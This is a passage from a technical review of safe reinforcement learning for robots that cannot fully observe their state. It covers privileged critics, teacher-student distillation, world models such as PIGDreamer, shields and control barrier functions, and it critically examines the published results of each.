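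Baisero and Amato prove that the critic with both inputs is unbiased. Averaged over the correct belief, its values equal the value of the history:

$$V^{\pi}(h) = \sum_s b(s)\, V^{\pi}(h,s)$$

Baisero and Amato tested the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each setting. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, the agent reaches a fork between heaven and hell, and must first visit a priest to find out which is which. Only the agent whose critic had both history and state learned to solve these two tasks. The agent with the state-only critic failed completely on four of the eight tasks, settled slowly on inferior behavior in two, became unstable in one, and did well in one. Baisero and Amato point out that an influential earlier robot experiment with state-only critics used images that showed the whole workspace, so hardly anything was hidden.

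*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) explains part of the advantage that critics given the state have over critics without it. A policy with limited memory can have the same memory contents after histories that imply different beliefs about the state, which the paper calls aliasing. A critic given only those contents learns partly from its own predictions for later steps, and aliasing makes it converge to the wrong values. The state and the memory contents together have the Markov property, so a critic given both avoids this error.

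In their bound on the critic's error, aliasing adds a separate term. If the belief implied by the memory differs from the true belief by $e$ at every step, and the critic observes $m$ rewards before relying on its own prediction, the term is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}} = \frac{2e}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^m)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $e = 0.1$ and $m = 1$, this is 20, although the largest possible total reward is 10. With $m = 10$, it falls to about 3. The formula shows which error disappears when the critic has the state, but it is too loose to estimate how much an actual policy gains. The proof also covers only linear critics and memory with fixed rules, and it doesn't include a cost limit. Another error term, from fitting the policy update to the critic's values, can be larger when the critic has the state.

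Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) give a stronger theoretical argument in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*. They prove that access to the state makes learning more efficient in several known classes of POMDPs, including problems in which the last $L$ observations and actions determine the state. For this class, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) explain in *To Distill or Decide?* that the number of samples a learner needs without the state can grow exponentially with $L$, as it did with run length in the combination-lock problem. With the state, the learner needs only a polynomial number. The blind corner is outside this class. Cai and colleagues also assume that the state information is exact, and most of their results are for small problems with tables of values.

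The sensors determine the highest reward a policy can earn within the safety limit. Giving the critic the simulator state can help the policy approach that reward sooner, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

### Teachers and the imitation gap

Teacher-student training, also known as distillation, uses the state more directly:

1. Train a teacher by reinforcement learning, with the exact state as its input.
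2. Run a policy in the simulator and record, at each step, the student's observation and the action the teacher would choose.
3. Train the student to predict the teacher's action from its own observations.

In behavior cloning, the teacher drives in step 2. In DAgger, the student drives while the teacher labels each situation, and steps 2 and 3 repeat, so the student also gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Engineers deploy only the student. This approach is attractive because the teacher can learn to act without interpreting images, and the student can then learn from the teacher's actions while it learns to interpret images.

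The weakness of the method is the imitation gap, the part of the teacher's behavior that the student cannot copy. When several states are consistent with the student's history, the closest copy of the teacher's action probabilities is their average under the belief:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid h) = \sum_s b(s)\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)$$

In the two-corridor example, the teacher always takes the clear corridor, so the student's training data contains no detours. A student without a sensor therefore picks a corridor at random on every run and hits the hazard on half of them, five times the rate that the cost limit of 0.1 allows. It earns a reward of 10, the same as its teacher, while the best policy within the limit earns 5.2.

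A sensor doesn't fully solve this. With the 90% sensor, a student that matches the teacher's action probabilities takes the corridor that looks clear 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. Its cost is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, nearly twice the limit. If it always takes the teacher's more probable action, its cost is exactly 0.1. A student that outputs a steering angle and minimizes squared error can do worse than either, because averaging left and right can steer it into whatever is between the corridors.

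At the blind corner, the teacher drives at full speed on the 95% of runs when nobody is there. The student goes at full speed on a random 95% of runs and causes 0.019 collisions per run, against a limit of 0.01. Tightening the teacher's cost limit wouldn't help, because the teacher's cost is already zero. Nothing raises the multiplier $\lambda$ while the teacher trains, so the teacher's behavior doesn't reflect the trade-off between speed and collisions that the student must make.

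### When copying works

Copying the teacher works well when observations nearly determine the state. Song and colleagues measure how far a problem is from meeting this condition by its decodability error, the average probability that the state is not the most likely one. They prove that the distribution of an ideal student's runs differs from the teacher's, in total variation, by at most twice the sum of these errors over all steps.

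If the robot is uncertain only at the blind corner, the decodability error is 0.05 and the bound is 0.1. The student can therefore lose at most a tenth of the largest possible total reward, which is reassuring. The bound is much less reassuring for safety, because it also allows the probability of a collision to rise by 0.1, ten times the limit. The actual value is 0.019, which is still too high. A student can thus be a good copy by the usual standards and still violate a strict limit on rare harm.

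Random events make copying harder. Song and colleagues analyze a model in which each observation identifies the state except with a small probability $\delta$. If the state changes predictably, successive observations narrow the belief, and the loss from copying with perfect beliefs is at most proportional to $\delta$, however long the run. If the state also changes at random, those changes can add uncertainty as fast as observations remove it. In their worst case, the difference between teacher and student grows in proportion to $\delta$ times the number of steps until it reaches a constant, and longer memory doesn't reduce it.

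Their experiments used three simulated locomotion tasks: a walker running, a dog walking and a humanoid walking. The students normally had a window of three observations. Without added randomness, DAgger got the best results on all three tasks and learned faster than reinforcement learning without the state, even counting the teacher's training time. Behavior cloning kept up only on the easier walker task. The researchers then added random noise to the motors of the humanoid and the dog. The advantage of reinforcement learning generally grew with the noise. Longer windows sometimes helped reinforcement learning but didn't help DAgger.

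The tasks have no cost limit, so they can't show which method causes less harm. For a warehouse robot, the most important randomness probably comes from the people around it, which by this analysis is a reason not to rely on copying alone.

Song and colleagues also found that a teacher trained with more motor noise than the student's environment has can produce a better student. When that environment had a motor noise of 0.2, some of these teachers improved the humanoid student a lot and the dog student slightly. Such teachers tend to act similarly in similar states, so it matters less if the student confuses two of those states. This could help a robot that can't sense an obstacle's exact position, because a teacher with unreliable motors has to stay farther away from the obstacle. It wouldn't help with the two corridors, since a teacher with noisy motors still observes which one is clear.

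### Teachers that use only what students can infer

A more direct remedy is to prevent the teacher from using information that the student lacks. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, do this by training two encoders, networks that turn an observation into a short list of numbers. One encoder takes the teacher's observation and the other takes the student's. Each round of training has three stages:

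1. The teacher acts in the simulator, and the program stores both observations of every state it visits.
2. The encoders learn to give nearly the same numbers for two observations of the same state, and different numbers for different states. What only the teacher can observe doesn't help with this, so the encoders tend to drop it.
3. The encoders stay fixed while reinforcement learning improves the policy, whose only input is the numbers from the teacher's encoder.

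At deployment, the student's encoder replaces the teacher's, and the policy stays the same. The separation between stages 2 and 3 is essential. When the researchers let the policy's learning signal also change the encoders, the teacher's private information leaked back in, and the student's success rate on the Corners task fell from 100% to 28%.

Corners takes place on a 9-by-9 grid, and only the teacher is told which corner is the target. In TunnelVision, the teacher receives the obstacles in all neighboring cells, while the student receives only those in the three cells in front of it. In CollectHealth, the agent gathers boxes in a 3D room. The teacher is given the boxes' exact positions, and the student has a camera. In QuarterCheetah, the agent controls a simulated runner, and the student receives only half of each image. The table gives the student's success rate for the first three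 tasks and its total reward for the last, averaged over five training runs.

| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −268 |
| DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| COSIL | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −308 |
| SITT | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 721 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |
| Reinforcement learning on the student's observations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |

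COSIL trains the student by reinforcement learning and also rewards it for agreeing with the teacher. SITT trains the teacher and student together and penalizes the teacher for actions the student can't easily imitate. This also made the teacher worse at its task.

Two checks support the researchers' explanation. When they gave the students the same information as the teachers, all four other imitation methods matched or came close to their teachers, so the missing information must have caused most of the failures. They also trained a separate network to predict the target corner from the RAIL teacher's encoded observation. It was right 25.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected by chance, but it predicted the agent's own position perfectly.

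The last row of the table shows that in Corners and TunnelVision, reinforcement learning without any teacher did as well as RAIL and better than every other method. The privileged teachers had made the problem harder. RAIL has a clear advantage only in the two tasks with images. Part of its lead in one of these, QuarterCheetah, may come from tuning, because reinforcement learning from images was unstable at the standard learning rate and the researchers reduced the rate to a fifteenth of that.

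A success rate can also hide what the student loses without the information. In Corners, an agent that knows the target needs four moves, while one that visits the corners in turn may need 28. Both succeed within the 60 moves allowed. RAIL closes the gap between teacher and student partly by making the teacher search too.

*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports the same success rates for their method in TunnelVision and CollectHealth, but it isn't an independent replication. Neither paper includes a cost limit or a physical robot, and the researchers give no formal guarantee that the student can reproduce the teacher's policy. In the two-corridor example, a RAIL-style teacher with a cost limit would have to choose without knowing where the hazard is, so it should learn to take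 the detour on 80% of its runs, though nobody has yet shown this in an experiment.

### A world model shaped by the state

World models can use the simulator state during training without a teacher. Informed Dreamer (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst) trains the model's internal representation to predict the privileged information from ordinary observations. Scaffolder (Hu and colleagues) also gives the state to the critics and to the networks that predict reward, and uses an additional privileged actor to explore. Neither method originally had a cost limit.

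Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, designed a method of this kind for safe reinforcement learning. It builds on the same family of world models as SafeDreamer and trains two of them side by side:

1. The robot acts in the simulator, and the program records camera images, privileged information, actions, rewards and costs.
2. An image model learns to predict how its representation of the camera images will change after each action. A privileged model does the same for the simulator's information.
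3. A third representation combines the image with the privileged information. Training pulls it and the image model's representation toward each other, so that the image model learns to infer as much of the hidden information as it can.
4. Networks that have access to the privileged information learn to predict reward and cost.
5. Both models predict 15 steps ahead for the same sequence of actions. The actor chooses those actions from the image model's representation, while the reward and cost critics use both models.
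6. The program updates the actor to increase reward, with a multiplier penalty when the predicted cost exceeds the limit.

At deployment, only the image model and the actor remain. The privileged model, the predictors and the critics are no longer necessary.

The alignment in step 3 cannot reveal a person who has not appeared in any image. At best, the representation can encode how likely it is that such a person is present. In the imagined runs in step 5, each model predicts its own future, and no imagined image passes between them. If the privileged model predicts that a person steps into view, the image model may not predict the same event, in which case the actor gets no practice reacting to it.

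In a task with a simulated drone, the privileged information includes the relative positions of the hazards. It also includes gyroscope and accelerometer readings and the drone's last three actions, which a real drone would have. Part of the benefit in this task may therefore come from ordinary sensors that the camera-only policy lacks.

### What PIGDreamer achieved

The deployed policy received 64-by-64-pixel color images from a camera on the robot. Huang, Wang and colleagues trained each method for 4 million simulator steps. On Safety-Gymnasium, they used five tasks and three training runs, with a cost limit of 2 per 1,000-step episode. They also ran tests on three tasks from Guard, another simulated benchmark, with walking "ants" and a humanoid. The table gives the Guard averages.

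| Method | Reward | Cost | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer, no privileged information | 4.52 | 4.24 | 15.0 |
| Direct distillation from a privileged teacher | 1.08 | 11.87 | 21.5 |
| Informed Dreamer with a cost limit | 3.27 | 4.43 | 16.5 |
| Scaffolder with a cost limit | 3.38 | 4.67 | 25.3 |
| PIGDreamer | 10.68 | 4.59 | 19.1 |

The PIGDreamer paper reports a 136% improvement in performance over other privileged methods, for 28% more training time. But both figures match the comparison with SafeDreamer, which uses no privileged information. PIGDreamer's reward is 216% higher than that of Scaffolder, the strongest of the other privileged methods.

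The 136% gain is in reward alone. PIGDreamer's average cost on Guard was 8% higher than SafeDreamer's, so the robot did much more of its task at about the same level of harm. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from one task, in which an ant avoids hazards, where the reward rose from 2.54 to 14.18. On the humanoid task, both methods had a cost of more than 10, about five times the limit that Huang, Wang and colleagues used in Safety-Gymnasium. The comparison gave each method the same number of steps rather than the same training time, so we don't know how much SafeDreamer would have improved with 28% more time.

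Informed Dreamer and Scaffolder use the simulator state in training, while SafeDreamer does not. Both methods did better than SafeDreamer on Safety-Gymnasium but worse on Guard. Huang, Wang and colleagues attribute the Guard results to the imitation gap, meaning that the agent cannot make up for the information it lacks at deployment.

Direct distillation was the worst method on Guard. On the five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the distilled student had an average reward of 9.5 and a cost of 6.9, compared with 12.6 and 1.3 for PIGDreamer. The student kept about three-quarters of the reward but had about five times the cost. This fits the prediction from the two-corridor example that missing information harms safety more than reward.

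PIGDreamer's safety record on Safety-Gymnasium is less clear than those averages suggest. In a separate comparison with older algorithms, its cost averaged 6.0, three times the limit, on four of the same five tasks. On one of them, in which a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, the two comparisons report costs of 2.0 and 12.5. These figures are hard to reconcile, and with only three training runs, a few bad policies could change an average considerably. The claim of nearly zero cost therefore needs replication.

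The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the alignment of representations, the privileged critics and predictors improved only slightly on a version with no privileged information. The researchers argue that better value estimates can guide the actor but can't make up for a representation that omits information the actor needs. This doesn't contradict the theory of Lambrechts and colleagues. A critic given the state removes errors caused by poor memory, but SafeDreamer's learned representation may already retain enough information about the past that few such errors remain.

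PIGDreamer did no better than SafeDreamer on the button task. An agent that had the privileged information even while acting also did no better, so that information was probably the wrong kind for the task. All of these results come from simulators, and the methods used the same simulated camera in training and at run time.

### Testing the theorem

Huang, Wang and colleagues support their design with a theorem. They define an asymmetric CPOMDP, in which the critic knows the state, and give each belief the value

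$$V_{\text{asym}}(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,V^*(s), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

They prove that $V_{\text{asym}}(b)$ is at least as high as $V_{\text{sym}}(b)$, the best value for an agent that acts on its belief. The inequality is correct because $V_{\text{asym}}(b)$ is an average that takes the best action separately in each state, while an agent that doesn't know the state has to choose one action for all of them.

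Their conclusion that privileged information leads to better policies doesn't follow. In the example of the two corridors with a penalty of 12 for each hit, an agent that knows the state takes the clear corridor and earns 10 wherever the hazard is, so $V_{\text{asym}} = 10$. Without a sensor, either corridor is worth $10 - 0.5 \times 12 = 4$, the same as the detour, so $V_{\text{sym}} = 4$. No training method can produce a sensorless policy worth more than 4. The value of 10 is an upper bound, and reaching it would require information the deployed robot doesn't have.

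The theorem's practical argument has a similar problem. $V^*$ is simpler than a value function over beliefs because it gives what an agent with full information could earn, which is easier to work out. It needs only one number per state, whereas exact planning over beliefs can require a rapidly growing set of vectors to represent the value function. With four actions and five observations, the maximum number of vectors is 4 after one step, 4,096 after two and about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ after three.

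Huang, Wang and colleagues also claim that ordinary CPOMDPs underestimate future risk, because expected costs under them are never higher than under the asymmetric version. They derive this by applying the same equation to cost, including the maximum over actions, which gives the cost of an agent that tries to do as much harm as possible. Knowing the state helps such an agent because it can then find the hazard every time, but a safe controller tries to keep cost low.

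For a single decision with cost $c(s,a)$, the full ordering is

$$\sum_s b(s) \min_a c(s,a) \;\le\; \min_a \sum_s b(s)\,c(s,a) \;\le\; \max_a \sum_s b(s)\,c(s,a) \;\le\; \sum_s b(s) \max_a c(s,a)$$

If the robot has to use one of the corridors, these four numbers are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Knowing the state raises the highest attainable cost from 0.5 to 1 but also lowers the lowest from 0.5 to 0. The ordering also reverses for the best policies under the limit, which have zero cost with the state and use the whole limit of 0.1 without a sensor.

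For a fixed policy, averaging the cost over the true states gives the same result as using a correct belief. A robot that always goes left has a cost of 1 if the hazard is on the left and 0 if it is on the right, so both methods give 0.5. This is Baisero and Amato's identity with cost in place of reward. A CPOMDP with a correct model therefore doesn't underestimate risk. The greater danger is averaging the costs of the best full-state policy, which gives zero for the two corridors even though a student that copies that policy hits the hazard half the time.

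The weaker claim that access to the state can make a cost critic that learns from images more accurate is plausible. PIGDreamer's critics estimate the current actor's cost from both representations, much like Baisero and Amato's critic, and don't compute $V_{\text{asym}}$. The flaw in the theorem's interpretation therefore doesn't undermine the experimental results.

### All the state, or only the deployed sensors

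Some engineers would train with all the state the simulator provides, because doing so takes little effort and can make a hard problem learnable. This approach has support from the Heaven-Hell tasks, the results of Cai and colleagues, and PIGDreamer's gains in reward. Others would train only on what the robot will have, so that the policy can't learn to depend on missing information and fewer things can go wrong. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns against accidentally giving the student an exact velocity or a contact label that won't exist on the robot. A policy with such a leak can pass every simulated test. Two results support training only on what the robot will have. Reinforcement learning without a teacher beat four imitation methods in Corners and TunnelVision, and SafeDreamer beat three privileged methods on Guard.

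The disagreement is mainly about teachers. A critic with both history and state leaves the objective unchanged, so the policy still has to earn reward and limit cost using its own observations. If the critic doesn't help, it mainly wastes some computing time. A teacher changes the objective to imitating an agent that has more information, and a student can imitate that agent well while exceeding the cost limit. The case is therefore stronger for privileged critics and aligned representations than for plain distillation, at least when the cost limit is strict.

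Distillation still makes sense when the observations show nearly everything that affects cost, as they may for a legged robot's balance on open ground. Physical robots have learned to walk this way. Even then, the student should probably finish by training on its own reward and cost, so that it can discover cautious actions, such as the detour, that its teacher never needed. Lee also notes that the student, not the teacher, has to pass the final evaluation. For safety, that evaluation has to count the student's collisions, because the failure in the two corridors would not show up in the student's reward or its agreement with the teacher.

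If the robot keeps learning after deployment, engineers have to replace the privileged critics with critics that use only observations, because the simulator's state is no longer available. Neither kind of critic reduces the sensing gap, so a policy can still learn to rely too heavily on its camera.

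## Shields and safety filters that work from uncertain estimates

An engineer who doesn't trust a trained policy can put a safety filter between it and the motors. The filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to harm. A shield is a safety filter computed from a discrete model. The designer tries to prove that the harm cannot happen, or that its probability stays below a stated bound, which is a stronger guarantee than a limit on expected cost. But the proof applies to a model of the machine and its sensors, and the filter has the same incomplete observations as the policy.

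### Tracking every possible state

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined a shield with deep reinforcement learning for agents that can't observe the state. Their shield keeps a list $B$ of every state that is consistent with the history. It starts with all possible initial states, and after action $a$ and observation $o$ it computes a new list:

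$$B' = \{\, s' : O(o \mid s') > 0 \ \text{ and } \ T(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \ \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}$$

This is the belief update without the probabilities. Engineers need to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are. If the only aim is to avoid bad states, the model can include transitions that never occur, as long as it includes every transition that does.

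Before training starts, a solver works out which lists of possible states are safe. A list is safe if a single policy, starting from any state on it, never enters a bad state and eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. The shield then allows an action only if every list that could follow is also safe. This blocks actions that do no harm now but can lead to a place with no safe way out.

In the two-corridor example, $B$ starts with two states, one with the hazard on the left and one with it on the right. Each corridor is unsafe in one of them, so the shield allows only the detour, which has a reward of 4. If the robot first drives to the window and sees the hazard on the left, $B$ shrinks to one state, and the shield allows the right corridor too.

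The 90% sensor never has this effect because both readings are possible in both states, so neither state ever leaves the list. Even after ten independent readings that all point left, when the probability that the hazard is on the right is about 1 in 3.5 billion, the shield still allows only the detour. Under the expected-cost limit of 0.1, a robot with this sensor earned 10.

### The effect on safety and learning

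Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six gridworld tasks with 37 to 5,976 states. In one, an agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. In another, a rover with noisy position and battery readings has to recharge on the way to its goal. The table shows, for one learning algorithm, the number of episodes out of 5,000 in which the agent broke the safety rule, averaged over the tasks.

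| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The theorem guarantees the zeros because the simulated world had exactly the transitions in the shield's model. The zeros confirm that the program works, but not that engineers could write a complete model of a real building.

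The shield also sped up learning in most tasks. In the maze, an agent acting at random crashes after about 12 steps without the shield. With the shield, it survives and reaches the goal after about 47 steps, so it finds the reward much sooner. The benefit came from blocking actions, not just from extra information. An unshielded maze agent given its observation, the list of possible states and the list of allowed actions still did worse than a shielded agent given only the observation.

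Shielding can also lower reward. When episodes were very short, the shielded rover kept turning back to recharge and never reached its goal in time, while an unshielded rover that risked running out of fuel often reached it.

The number of possible lists doubles with each extra state, and even the maze with 37 states has about 137 billion. The solver becomes too slow for large problems, even though it doesn't examine the lists one by one. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore splits the model into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid. Each part includes the states just across its border, and a solver computes a separate shield for it. At run time, the agent may take only actions that all the local shields allow.

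They tested this on larger versions of four of the earlier tasks. The largest problem that a single shield could handle had 10,368 states and took 1,510 seconds to solve, compared with 213 seconds in parts. The largest problem of known size that they solved in parts had 49,235 states and took 4,601 seconds. The paper claims an improvement of two orders of magnitude, but these sizes differ by a factor of about five. (The full size of one other task is unknown, because even counting its states took too long.)

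Agents with local shields had no violations. During learning, they reached the goal in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with no shield. After learning, both kinds of shielded agent reached it in 95% of runs. The violation counts for unshielded agents are probably not a new measurement, because they are identical to those in the 2022 paper even though that paper averaged over six tasks.

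A warehouse still has far too many states for these methods. A floor of 20 by 20 meters, divided into 10-centimeter squares, has 40,000 positions for the robot. Adding one person gives 1.6 billion states, even without including speeds.

### Using measured error rates

A shield can be less cautious if it accounts for how often the sensors are wrong. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, agree that Carr and colleagues' shield is sound but show that it can be too conservative to use. They estimate error rates from labeled data and put a confidence interval around each one. Their shield tracks a set of beliefs that covers every error rate in the intervals. It allows an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under every belief in the set.

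Suppose engineers test the corridor sensor 100 times and it is right 90 times. A standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 82% to 95%. After one reading that shows the corridor clear, the probability that it is clear is therefore at least 82%. After two independent readings that agree, the probability is at least 96%. With a threshold of 90%, the shield opens the corridor after the second reading.

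The guarantee holds only while the true error rates stay inside the intervals. If dirt lowers the sensor's accuracy to 70%, the corridor is only 84% likely to be clear after two readings that agree, but the shield still calculates at least 96%. Scarbro and Mangal also assume that the machine's dynamics are known exactly. In four simulated domains, including an aircraft that follows a taxiway by camera, their shield and its variants improved safety over earlier methods. The version with the full guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and a faster, sampling-based version doesn't have the same guarantee.

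Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues had earlier used a simpler method on the taxiing problem in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025). They calibrated the image classifier to return a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, instead of a single best guess. The shield allows an action only if it is safe from every position in the set. The aircraft was less likely to reach an unsafe state with this shield than with one that used only the best guess.

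The calibration is valid only if new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Scarbro and Mangal point out that a new controller can break this condition by steering the machine into different states. The probability also applies to each image separately. With 95% coverage, about five sets in a hundred do not contain the true position.

Small risks add up even when perception is perfect. Scarbro and colleagues prove that if a shield allows only actions with a risk of at most $\lambda$, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps is at most

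$$1-(1-\lambda)^n$$

With $\lambda = 0.001$ and 100 steps, this is about 9.5%. The proof assumes that the machine never reaches a state where the shield allows no action.

### Barrier functions for continuous motion

Robots move continuously, so their filters usually rely on a formula instead of a list of states. A control barrier function $h(x)$ is a function of the state that stays at or above zero while the machine is safe. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall under a command $u$:

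$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

Let $h$ be the distance to a forbidden zone, and let the filter limit the robot's approach speed to $\gamma h$, with $\gamma$ equal to 1 per second. The robot may approach at up to 2 m/s when it is 2 m away and 0.2 m/s when it is 0.2 m away. Because the permitted speed shrinks with the distance, $h$ never becomes negative. At every control step, the filter chooses the command within this limit that is closest to the policy's own.

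Distance alone is a poor choice of $h$ for a robot that needs time to brake. If $d$ is the distance to a stationary obstacle, $v$ the speed and $a$ the strongest deceleration, a better choice is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

When the robot brakes fully, its distance to the obstacle and its braking distance shrink at the same rate, so $h$ stays constant. The robot therefore always has at least one safe command.

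A real filter has only an estimate $\hat x$ of the state. If the estimate is never off by more than $\epsilon$, and $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of error, then

$$h(x) \ge h(\hat x) - L\epsilon$$

The filter can keep the true $h$ nonnegative by keeping the estimated $h$ at or above $L\epsilon$, a safety margin derived from the bound on the estimation error.

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s that can brake at 3 m/s² needs 1.5²/(2 × 3) = 0.375 m to stop. If its information is 0.15 seconds old, it travels another 0.225 m before it reacts. If its position estimate can be off by 0.1 m, it needs another 0.1 m. The total is 0.70 m, nearly twice the braking distance.

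The margin works only if the error bound is correct. Suppose the robot starts to react when it estimates that an obstacle is 0.70 m away, but the estimate is 0.3 m too high. The obstacle is then only 0.4 m away, and the robot hits it at about 1.1 m/s.

### Filters for estimated states

The safe command is obvious in the braking example, but not for many machines. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a backup controller, such as one that brings the machine to rest. The filter predicts the path the machine would take under the backup controller, starting from its estimated state. It then computes a tube around that path, wide enough to contain the true path, and requires the whole tube to stay safe and end in a region where the machine can remain.

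The researchers prove that the machine then stays safe and that a suitable command always exists within the limits of its motors. The proof requires a known bound on the estimation error at all times. In their most general formula, the tube grows exponentially with the length of the prediction. If an error of 0.1 m grows at a rate of 1 per second, the tube's radius reaches 0.74 m after two seconds, which would block most of a warehouse aisle. They give tighter formulas for some systems. They tested the method in numerical simulations.

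Estimating fewer quantities can also reduce the problem. Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026), in *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, point out that the filter needs only one number for each safety constraint, not the whole state. The margin has to cover errors in only one direction, because an estimate that understates safety only makes the machine more cautious. Their proof covers linear systems with a known bound on the initial error.

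Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, drop the usual assumption that the value of $h$ is available to the filter everywhere. Their filter applies the constraint only within sensing range and phases it in smoothly as an obstacle gets closer. They prove that the robot stays safe if the exact value of $h$ is available within that range. But their model places no limit on the commands, so in effect the robot can brake as hard as necessary. The robot in the stopping example would need a range of at least 0.70 m. Smaili and Berkane tested the filter only numerically.

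Computing $h$ is harder with cameras because the filter needs the shapes, positions and velocities of the obstacles. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* addresses this by training a camera-only filter to copy one that has the exact state, though copying brings back the imitation gap. The 2026 paper notes that several earlier vision-based filters assume static surroundings.

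Engineers can also train a neural network to serve as the barrier or shield, as in REASAN, a navigation system for legged robots, but they must then verify or test what the network has learned. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports hardware tests on a wheeled robot in which the learned barrier's value briefly became negative and an extra physical margin prevented a collision. The paper describes its support for the safety conditions as empirical, not as a formal verification.

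### Objects the robot never detected

The main objection to all these margins is that an error bound for detected objects doesn't cover objects the robot never detected. If the lidar misses a person in a dark coat, the filter computes $h$ from whatever else is nearby. The 0.1 m allowance for position error doesn't help, because the filter has no estimated position for that person.

A shield that tracks possible states can account for a person the lidar missed, but only if its model includes the possibility of an empty scan when someone is there. An empty scan then never rules the person out, and the robot may never go at full speed through an aisle where a person might be. If the model rules out missed detections, the robot can use the aisle, but the safety guarantee is false. A model that uses measured error rates falls between these extremes, provided that the tests included people in dark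 coats.

Engineers have three main ways to handle incomplete sensing: treat unseen space as occupied, slow the system down, or monitor the sensors. Each handles some of the cases and reduces performance somewhat.

#### Treating unseen space as occupied

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, built a filter for obstacles that may be hidden behind others. They show that an ordinary filter fails at a blind crossing because it reacts only to detected obstacles, so it can let the robot reach a point where no command avoids a collision once a hidden obstacle appears. They assume that an obstacle could be anywhere out of sight and could move in any direction up to a known top speed. The filter lets the robot proceed only while a backup maneuver would stay clear of everywhere that obstacle could reach.

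The loss of speed is easy to estimate for the robot in the stopping example. While the robot reacts and brakes, a hidden person walking at speed $w$ can come closer by $w\,(t_{\text{delay}} + v/a)$. The table adds this distance to the stopping distance for $w = 1.5$ m/s.

| Robot speed | Stopping distance | Clearance needed from unseen space | Time to travel 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.70 m | 1.68 m | 6.7 s |
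| 0.75 m/s | 0.31 m | 0.91 m | 13.3 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.22 m | 0.69 m | 20 s |

A robot that passes 0.91 m from shelving therefore has to halve its speed near the corner. If it does so for 3 m of every 10 m, its trips take 30% longer. A cyclist or forklift moving faster than the assumed top speed would still break the guarantee.

Kim and colleagues prove that the filter always finds a safe command and avoids every hidden obstacle that behaves as assumed, provided the robot passes a new check whenever an observation changes the predicted region. Moving obstacles can create new hiding places that make this check fail. The program also checks the backup path only at selected moments. In simulation, they ran 100 random scenarios for each robot type and obstacle density. At the highest densities, the filter succeeded in 86% of trials with a robot that steers like a car and 70% with one that has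 to accelerate and brake. It did better than the five methods they compared it with, but the other trials ended in a collision or with no allowed command.

They also staged a blind crossing with two small wheeled robots and a wall. The robot collided when it used an ordinary filter, but with OcclusionCBF it steered away before the other robot came into view. This shows that the method can run on a real machine, but one staged scenario can't give a collision rate. The method also covers only hidden obstacles. In the simulated trials, every controller received the exact position and velocity of each visible obstacle, so the trials didn't test what happens when the lidar misses a person in plain view.

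*A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (Paudel, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to unmapped space. The drone has one barrier for mapped obstacles and another for the edge of the map, and it must stay at least 0.35 m from both. The guarantee assumes that the map is correct and nothing moves. The researchers also capped the speed at 0.20 m/s, so a 10 m aisle takes at least 50 seconds.

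The drone touched nothing in three indoor flights, but this is weak evidence of safety. Some flights ended early because the battery ran low or the operator stepped in when the drone got too close to something. In one flight, the drone came within 0.25 m of an obstacle, leaving 3 cm beyond its 0.22 m radius, and the obstacle barrier was briefly negative. The barrier for unmapped space went negative in all three flights, with a lowest value of −0.97, which corresponds to a position about 0.7 m inside unmapped space. The margins and low speed may have helped prevent contact as much as the proof did.

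#### Slowing down

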